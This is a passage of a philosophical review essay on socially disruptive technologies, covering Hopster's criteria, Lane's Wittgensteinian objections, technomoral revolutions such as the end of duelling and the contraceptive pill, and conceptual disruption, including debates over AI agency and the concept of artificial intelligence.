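A more serious difficulty is that a high total score cannot justify a ban unless we already know that the disruption is undesirable. Marchiori and colleagues say the comparison helps to explain why it is reasonable to regulate social scoring more strictly than recruitment. But they also say disruption is neither good nor bad in itself, and on that view a technology could score high on most of the dimensions and be a great benefit. They also propose using the method to help decide which technologies most need public discussion when their risks are unclear, and it is more convincing in that role.

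### Lane's objections

Benedict Lane, a philosopher at Delft, thinks philosophers have not yet properly explained what social disruption is. In *Socially Disruptive Technologies, Moral Progress, and Rule Following*, Lane (2025) compares it to illness and sets five requirements for a good account. The account should distinguish disrupted inquiry from healthy inquiry, fit people's experience of disruption, identify what makes the disruption social, explain how overcoming it can count as progress, and explain how technologies cause it.

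Lane's direct objection to Hopster concerns the social element. In a footnote to the 2021 paper, Hopster says that he uses "social" in a generic sense, so that a change in the cognition or sensory experience of individuals can count as technosocial disruption. Lane finds it strange to include cases that have no social component. A brain implant that altered how its one user sees colours might well disrupt that person's life, but it need not change anything in society. Lane is right, and Hopster's own definition supports the objection, since it refers to the breakdown of a *societal* equilibrium. Hopster could drop the footnote without losing much, because writing, one of his examples of a technology that changed how people think, did so across whole societies.

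Lane mainly criticizes a view found in work by Philip Nickel, Olya Kudina and Ibo van de Poel, which Lane calls the "epistemic account". On this account, a technology is morally disruptive when it leaves people without enough reason to settle what they ought to do, which prompts them to inquire. For example, doctors with a patient on a ventilator did not know whether they could switch it off or use the patient's organs for transplants. Nickel and his co-authors contrast this with an imaginary world in which the contraceptive pill arrives and everyone simply adjusts to new sexual norms, so moral routines change without disruption.

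Lane replies first that uncertainty and heated argument are normal in healthy moral inquiry, so uncertainty alone cannot show that something has gone wrong. Science often advances because supporters of rival theories refuse to give up easily, and Lane thinks morality benefits from the same stubbornness. Lane also objects that the account treats collective uncertainty as little more than the uncertainty of many individuals. No single doctor could have resolved the status of ventilated patients by gathering more evidence, because the community had to recognise brain death as the death of the person.

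These two objections have limited force against Hopster's account, because uncertainty is only one of its seven criteria. Lane also builds on Hopster's idea of deep disruption, in which people lose their "normative, theoretical and conceptual bearings". According to Lane, this happens when a community loses its "deep agreement", the shared sense of how to apply concepts and rules that people need even to disagree.

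The argument for this view draws on Wittgenstein's remarks about following rules. Understanding the word "dead" can't mean grasping a rule that already settles every new case, because to know whether we were applying that rule correctly to a ventilated patient, we would need a second rule for interpreting it, then a third for interpreting the second, and so on. Nor can each person's own understanding be the standard, because then whatever seemed right to someone would be right. Lane concludes that the standard comes from what a community agrees to count as going on in the same way. Nothing deeper guarantees that this agreement will last. A new technology is therefore the occasion for its breakdown rather than the cause, and Lane doubts that anyone can "get ahead" of social disruption.

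If this is correct, it threatens Hopster's project more than the point about individuals does, because grading a technology's disruptiveness is an attempt to anticipate the disruption. But Lane's conclusion is too strong. Even if nothing guarantees that agreement will last, we can have evidence about where it is likely to fail. Lane accepts that a long record of agreement makes it reasonable to expect more agreement. By the same reasoning, the trouble over the ventilator is some reason to expect trouble from other technologies that blur the line between life and death.

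### The 2026 definition

Anderson and colleagues propose a new definition that emphasizes the burden disruption puts on people. SDTs challenge people's capacity for normative orientation (roughly, the ability to tell which norms apply and what they require) and their capacity to coordinate joint action. Deepfakes, one of the paper's examples, could affect both. If people can no longer tell genuine recordings from fake ones, they may not know when they are entitled to believe what they see, and a jury or a newsroom will find it harder to agree on what happened.

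Parts of this idea had appeared earlier. Hopster and colleagues' 2023 textbook chapter already included "normative disorientation" in its description of social disruption. Marchiori and colleagues define SDTs partly by the need for new ways of thinking about norms, although they grade them by the older criteria. The 2026 definition is also meant to pick out the technologies that need ethical analysis because they are disruptive, which the seven criteria could not do without a threshold.

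In the imaginary world where everyone adjusts to the contraceptive pill immediately, the pill would still score high on several of the 2021 criteria, because it quickly changes important norms in many people's lives. But it would presumably not be disruptive on the 2026 account, because nobody becomes disoriented.

If disruption is a burden, it matters who has the means to cope with it. Anderson and colleagues stress that people may have unequal access to these resources. A livestock farmer with savings, for instance, could adapt to cultured meat more easily than one in debt. *Rethinking disruptive technologies* (2026), a rival account from the same year, reaches a similar conclusion through niche construction theory, which studies how organisms alter their surroundings and then have to live in them. On that account, technologies disrupt the niches people live in and put pressure on them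 to adapt. The harms and benefits are uneven because people differ in their abilities and resources for adapting.

The new definition also changes Hopster's view of whether disruption is bad. In 2021 he saw no conceptual reason to evaluate it positively or negatively, and the 2025 paper says it is not inherently problematic. Anderson and colleagues, however, hold that SDTs characteristically have a negative side, at least in a narrow sense, because the disorientation is burdensome. This negative side is only pro tanto, so an SDT may still contribute to significant moral progress. Birth control, another of their examples, plausibly did so by giving women more control over their lives, even though it unsettled sexual norms.

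The two positions agree that a disruption can turn out well overall. They are harder to reconcile on how to evaluate the disruption itself, and since Hopster and Lundgren co-wrote both papers, they seem to have changed their minds. The later view is better because it can explain why people disoriented by a disruption may deserve help even if society ends up better off. It also fits the everyday sense of "disruption", which Hopster wanted his concept to respect from the start. It brings him close to Lane, who regards disruption as bad in the way an illness is, while allowing that an illness can lead someone to live better afterwards.

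The emphasis on joint action largely answers Lane's objection about individuals. If a technology has to interfere with joint action to count as an SDT, the implant that alters one person's vision no longer qualifies. However, the paper's abstract mentions both capacities without specifying whether a technology must challenge both. If a loss of normative orientation is enough, Lane could raise the objection again. The definition also answers Lane's first complaint about the epistemic account fairly well, because people can argue fiercely about a moral question without losing their normative orientation.

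Lane's doubt about prediction remains. Anderson and colleagues want to help people identify which technologies need scrutiny as SDTs, but for a technology that is only beginning to spread, this requires predicting whether people will become disoriented and which of them will have the means to recover.

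## How technology changes morality and its concepts, 2022 to 2026

To predict that kind of disorientation, we need some idea of how technologies change morality. In *Pistols, pills, pork and ploughs*, Hopster, Arora and colleagues (2022) look for one in history, examining four cases in which moral norms have radically changed, or may be changing, and technology seems to have contributed.

### Technomoral revolutions

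They define a technomoral revolution as a radical change in the morally significant practices of a group or society, in which technology plays a "noteworthy role". The change need not be an improvement. Technology need not be its main cause, and may only make the change possible or trigger it once other causes are in place.

Hopster and colleagues' most original case is the end of duelling in Britain by the mid-nineteenth century, which the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah had already described as a moral revolution. Gentlemen duelled to defend their honour, and kept doing so long after critics had made the moral case against it. According to Appiah, duelling lost its point partly because businessmen and tradesmen took it up, so it no longer marked a man as a gentleman. Hopster and colleagues suggest that the pistol made it possible for these men to duel.

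For most of the sixteenth to eighteenth centuries, duellists used swords. Aristocrats owned swords and learned to fence when young, while few other people did either. During the eighteenth century duellists switched to pistols, partly because they thought pistols were fairer. A pistol required much less practice, and men outside the aristocracy could get one more easily. As more of these men fought, duelling lost the exclusiveness that had made it worth the risk, and cartoonists ridiculed duellists. People came to see the duel as vulgar or comical, and a gentleman could no longer protect his reputation by fighting one.

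Pistols made duelling less deadly, so they did not end it by making it too dangerous. Early pistols often missed, and when accuracy improved, duellists discouraged the use of sights and rifling. Few gentlemen carried pistols, so they had to fetch them first, which gave tempers time to cool.

The weak point in this explanation is the claim that duelling declined because it spread to the middle class. The historian Robert Shoemaker, whose research supplies most of the details about weapons, rejects that claim. In his London data for 1660–1724 and 1775–1800, the vast majority of duellists in both periods were gentlemen, although the share of other men rose. He thinks that men of honour came to be expected to show gentleness and self-control, and that they could defend their names through lawsuits and newspaper statements instead. If he is right, the pistol changed how gentlemen fought but did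 little to make them stop. But his data end about half a century before duelling did, so they don't rule out a later influx of tradesmen.

The contraceptive pill is a more convincing case. Sex without reproduction probably could not have become so widely accepted without reliable contraception. In the early 1970s, 29% of Americans saw nothing wrong with premarital sex, and by the 2010s 55% did. Morality also influenced the technology. The birth control campaigner Margaret Sanger and the philanthropist Katherine McCormick helped pay for the research behind the pill in the 1950s because they wanted women to have more control over reproduction.

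The plough illustrates a slower process. Ploughing takes upper-body strength and is hard to combine with childcare, so in plough-using societies men did most of the farming. Economists have found that societies with this tradition have less equal gender norms today than those that farmed with hoes and digging sticks, even after controlling for income, religion and many other factors. The effect is small but robust. Hopster and colleagues explain it as "niche construction", meaning that the plough created conditions in which unequal norms were more likely to survive, and institutions such as dowries then reinforced them. They admit that this may not be a revolution, since nobody knows what the norms were before the plough.

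Moral change over meat is still incomplete. Many people object to factory farming but like meat, and cultured meat would make it easier for them to act on their objection. It might also lead people who had regarded factory farming as unavoidable to see it as wrong. Hopster and his co-authors draw here on Nigel Pleasants, who argues that having wage labour as an alternative helped to end slavery. But technology can also hinder such change. Antibiotics and vaccines made factory farming possible, and industrial farms keep the animals out of sight.

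These cases show several ways technology can change morality, but we cannot use them to estimate how often it does, because Hopster and his co-authors chose cases in which technology already appeared to be important.

### Should we hurry moral change or resist it?

People who foresee a possible moral revolution have to decide whether to act on it now. In *The normative significance of future moral revolutions* (2022), Danaher and Hopster set out eight possible responses and deliberately endorse none. Some concern what we should do and others what we should believe. The responses depend on how certain the change is and on ethical and metaethical assumptions.

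In this debate, moral conservatism favours slowing moral change, and moral accelerationism favours speeding it up. Suppose we expect our grandchildren to condemn eating meat. An accelerationist might give it up now and campaign for cultured meat, while a conservative might defend present norms until there is a better reason than a forecast to abandon them. We can't decide between them on the forecast alone, because moral change can be for the worse, as it plausibly was with the plough. Accelerationists therefore need a reason to think that our grandchildren will judge better than we do.

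### Gaps, overlaps and misalignments

Technology can also disrupt the concepts people use to discuss such questions. In *Conceptual Engineering and Philosophy of Technology*, Hopster and Löhr (2023) distinguish three kinds of conceptual disruption.

A conceptual gap arises when people have no concept for something a technology has produced. The ventilator created one, because neither "dead" nor "alive" clearly described some patients it kept breathing. Doctors filled the gap with the concept of brain death and rules for treating patients in that condition.

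In a conceptual overlap, two or more concepts, or two readings of one concept, fit the same case. If a person falls in love with a robot that behaves lovingly in return, a behaviourist will call the love mutual. Someone who thinks that love requires certain emotions and intentions will disagree, unless the robot has them. The philosophers Sven Nyholm and Lily Frank take the second view and worry that a robot could become a poor substitute for a fuller relationship. Hopster and Löhr expect robot makers to favour the behaviourist view, since it would help them sell robots.

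In a conceptual misalignment, a concept appears to fit, but using it works against people's own goals. Hopster and Löhr's example is a dispute from spring 2023. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit focused on large-scale technological risks, called for a pause in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4 and warned of "digital minds" that no one could reliably control. Critics at the DAIR Institute, a research group on AI ethics, replied that this language wrongly attributed agency to the systems, and that the people who built them were accountable. Hopster and Löhr interpret this reply as alleging a misalignment, in which calling a language model an agent helps its developers avoid responsibility.

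Hopster and colleagues concede in their textbook chapter that people may reasonably disagree about whether a case is a gap or an overlap. The ventilated patient, for example, could also be an overlap, since there were arguments for both "dead" and "alive". The classification matters because gaps and overlaps suggest different remedies. People fill a gap with a new concept, but they may resolve an overlap by choosing between existing concepts, or leave it alone if each is useful in its own context.

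The agency example has a different problem. Whether a language model is an agent depends partly on what it can do, and the wish to hold developers accountable is not evidence about that. We can also hold developers accountable without denying that the model is an agent. Employees are agents, and we still hold employers responsible for much of what they do at work. Hopster and Löhr partly recognise this when they say that responsibility may require more than agency, such as a human-like ability to respond to reasons. They worry about a "responsibility gap", in which people treat the system as an agent but nobody can justifiably be blamed for the harm it does. We could also close that gap by changing the rules on responsibility, without changing the concept of agency.

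### Preserving what concepts do

Philosophers usually describe conceptual engineering as a way of improving concepts. Sally Haslanger, for instance, proposed new definitions of "woman" and "man" to help in the fight for gender equality. Hopster and Löhr argue that when technology prompts conceptual engineering, the main aim is usually adaptation, which means keeping a system of concepts working as circumstances change.

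They defend this by comparing three moments in the history of the ventilator. Before it existed, doctors could generally tell the living from the dead and had no use for a concept of brain death. After it arrived, they had patients they could not classify as living or dead. Accepting the concept of brain death let them classify these patients. This was better than the second moment but not obviously better than the first, so the new concept restored a function that the old ones had lost. Adaptation can also mean defending an existing concept, as Nyholm and Frank do with love.

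This approach focuses on repairing concepts. In *Conceptualising conceptual resilience. A comparative approach*, Marchiori and Sta. Maria (2026) object that research on conceptual disruption has largely overlooked how concepts resist it. They build on a proposal by Björn Lundgren, another of Hopster's co-authors, to design concepts abstract enough to remain useful as technology changes. Lundgren defines information security as "appropriate access", relative to what the people involved need, so the definition can stay the same when the threats change. The drawback is that people will then argue about what is appropriate. Marchiori and Sta. Maria also count a concept as resilient if people keep it useful by adapting it. For example, lawyers adapted the concept of liability by adding strict liability, which requires no proof of intent or negligence.

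### Concepts as second-order mediators

Hopster next tried to fit concepts into a general account of how technology changes morality. Danaher and Sætra had proposed a taxonomy in 2023 with three types of change and six mechanisms. Technology can change decisions by adding or removing options or making them easier or harder to choose. It can change relationships by creating new ones, shifting the burdens and expectations within them, or changing the balance of power in society. It can also change perceptions through new information, mental models and metaphors.

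In *Conceptual Mediation in Technomoral Change*, Hopster, Rueda and Hillenbrink (2025) offer what they call a friendly amendment to the taxonomy. They argue that it neglects concepts, but they do not add concepts as a fourth type because concepts are involved in the other three. They call concepts "second-order mediators". Technology first changes people's decisions, relationships or perceptions, and concepts then shape what those changes mean for rights, duties and other moral norms.

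The ventilator's first-order effect was to give doctors the option of keeping such a patient's body going and the organs fit for transplant. Danaher and Sætra describe this as a change in decisions. But it was still unclear what doctors were allowed to do. The concept of brain death, which became more widely accepted after a Harvard Medical School committee reported on the question in 1968, supplied an answer. If the patient is already dead, switching off the ventilator does not kill anyone, and surgeons can take the organs without breaking the "dead donor rule", which forbids them to cause death by removing organs. Doctors would have had different duties towards the same patients if they had continued to classify them as alive.

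The history of transplants also complicates Hopster and Löhr's claim about preservation. The concept of brain death restored the line between life and death, but it also helped to justify the new practice of taking organs from people whose hearts were still beating. The concept therefore did more than preserve an old function, and whether it was an improvement depends on what we think of that practice.

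Hopster and colleagues distinguish three theses about how far moral change depends on concepts.

- **Weak:** concepts often mediate moral change, but not always. Smartphones led people to expect quick replies, and this may be a moral change even if nobody puts it in moral terms.
- **Moderate:** concepts always mediate moral change, because moral change requires a change in how people apply concepts such as "duty" or "right". The new expectation becomes moral only when it involves something like a duty to reply.
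- **Strong:** moral change also requires new or modified concepts. People who extend property norms to virtual worlds, for example, may end up with a new concept of "digital ownership".

They do not fully defend any of these, but they find the moderate thesis plausible. Much of its plausibility comes from a definition of moral change under which no example could count against it. Suppose people begin to resent slow replies, and to feel guilty about their own, without ever thinking of a duty to reply. Morality seems to have changed without a change in the use of moral concepts. A defender can answer that resentment and guilt already contain the idea of a broken duty, so a concept is involved after all. If they do not contain it, the defender can say that only behaviour and feelings have changed, not morality.

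The definition may still be good, but it needs an argument. It is also narrower than the one Hopster and his co-authors used in 2022, when they counted radical changes in "morally significant practices" and declined to say what makes a practice moral.

The word "mediation" raises a further difficulty. A mediator normally comes between a cause and its effect, but if moral change just is a change in how people apply moral concepts, the concepts are part of the effect. Hopster and colleagues come close to accepting this when they call conceptualisation "co-constitutive" of technology's moral effects.

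The weak thesis avoids these problems, and researchers could test it by comparing hospitals that had the same ventilators but accepted brain death at different times. If the hospitals' transplant practices diverged, then came together once the later ones accepted the concept, this would be evidence that the concept had an effect of its own. Hopster and his co-authors point out that the weak thesis is also enough to support the criticism of Danaher and Sætra.

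Familiar concepts can also prevent moral change. If people continue to reserve "moral agent" and "moral rights" for human beings, they may see no reason to change their norms for intelligent robots and AI systems.

### Technology, regulation and values

Institutions may also be second-order mediators, and Hopster had already examined one of them, the law. In *The technology triad*, Hopster and Maas (2023) observe that ethicists study how technology and values shape each other, while legal scholars study how technology and law shape each other. They propose studying all three together, because a technology that changes either values or the law can thereby change the other.

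Hopster and Maas use privacy as their historical example. Digital markets put the value of privacy under pressure, and the European Union adopted the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). They argue that the regulation then changed how privacy developed as an ethical value. An ethicist who looked only at technology and values would miss the law's role in this change.

They also distinguish two kinds of problem that AI can cause. Existing norms can handle a first-order problem, such as how to apply the rules of conduct in war to autonomous weapons. A second-order problem casts doubt on the norms themselves. For example, if nobody is responsible for what an autonomous weapon does, those rules may no longer make sense. Courts and legislators can respond to new technology by applying existing rules, extending them or writing new ones, and it may be unclear which response is right. Regulators,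 for instance, have variously classified cryptocurrencies as currencies, securities and commodities.

The triad gives policymakers more places to intervene, because they can try to change a technology's design, the law or the values at stake. It does less to solve the problem Hopster and Maas start from, that technology changes the standards we use to judge it. If information technology is altering what people mean by "truth" and "trust", ethicists must decide whether to judge it by the old meanings or the new ones. The law does not settle this, because it is changing too.

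Hopster and Maas regard AI as a prime example of a socially disruptive technology. In 2023 they thought its effects might eventually compare with those of the Industrial Revolution. Even if AI made no further progress, which they considered implausible, they thought the spread of existing techniques would have extensive effects on society.

### Is "artificial intelligence" a defective concept?

*Is ARTIFICIËLE INTELLIGENTIE een defectief concept?* (Hopster 2024) discusses four shortcomings of the concept of AI and asks whether they make it defective. Marchiori and Sta. Maria cite the article for the view that the concept is defective. According to their summary, it has a tainted history, encourages unrealistic expectations, distorts value judgements and makes "conceptual appropriation" possible, where, roughly, a group takes over a concept for its own purposes.

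Of these objections, the one about tainted history presumably applies mostly to "intelligence", a notion that people have used to rank races and defend eugenics. Whether expectations are unrealistic depends on what AI systems can do, which has changed a great deal since 2024. Companies can appropriate almost any attractive word, so this is a weak reason to single out this one. The objection about distorted value judgements is more serious, if calling a system "intelligent" leads people to trust or admire it more than its performance warrants.

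A defective concept may still be worth keeping. By Hopster and Löhr's functional standard, we should ask whether "artificial intelligence" still serves the purposes people need it for, and whether a replacement would serve them better. Hopster still uses the term, including in the title of the 2025 paper on AI governance that he wrote with Marchiori and others.

In his interview with Utrecht University, Hopster asks how we should define "creativity", "expertise" and "intelligence" in an age of AI, but does not offer definitions. He says technology changes how we think about such concepts and how we see ourselves, but we can influence the process, because a concept can also be "a tool for shaping reality". He traces the realisation that the ethics of technology matters to the arrival of self-driving cars about ten years earlier, when engineers had to consider whether a car facing an unavoidable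 accident should sacrifice its driver or hit three pedestrians. He takes no position on superintelligence, AI takeover or alignment in the interview or in his papers with Löhr and with Rueda and Hillenbrink.
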